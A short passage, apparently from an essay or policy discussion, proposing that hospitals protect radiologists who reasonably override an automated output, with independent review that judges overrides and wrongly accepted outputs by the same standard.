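A hospital could promise not to penalize anyone for a reasonable override, even one that turns out to be wrong. The promise shouldn't cover careless or prejudiced overrides, so someone other than the radiologist's line manager should review disputed cases. The reviewer should judge each decision by what the radiologist knew at the time and apply the same standard to cases where she accepted an output that turned out to be wrong.
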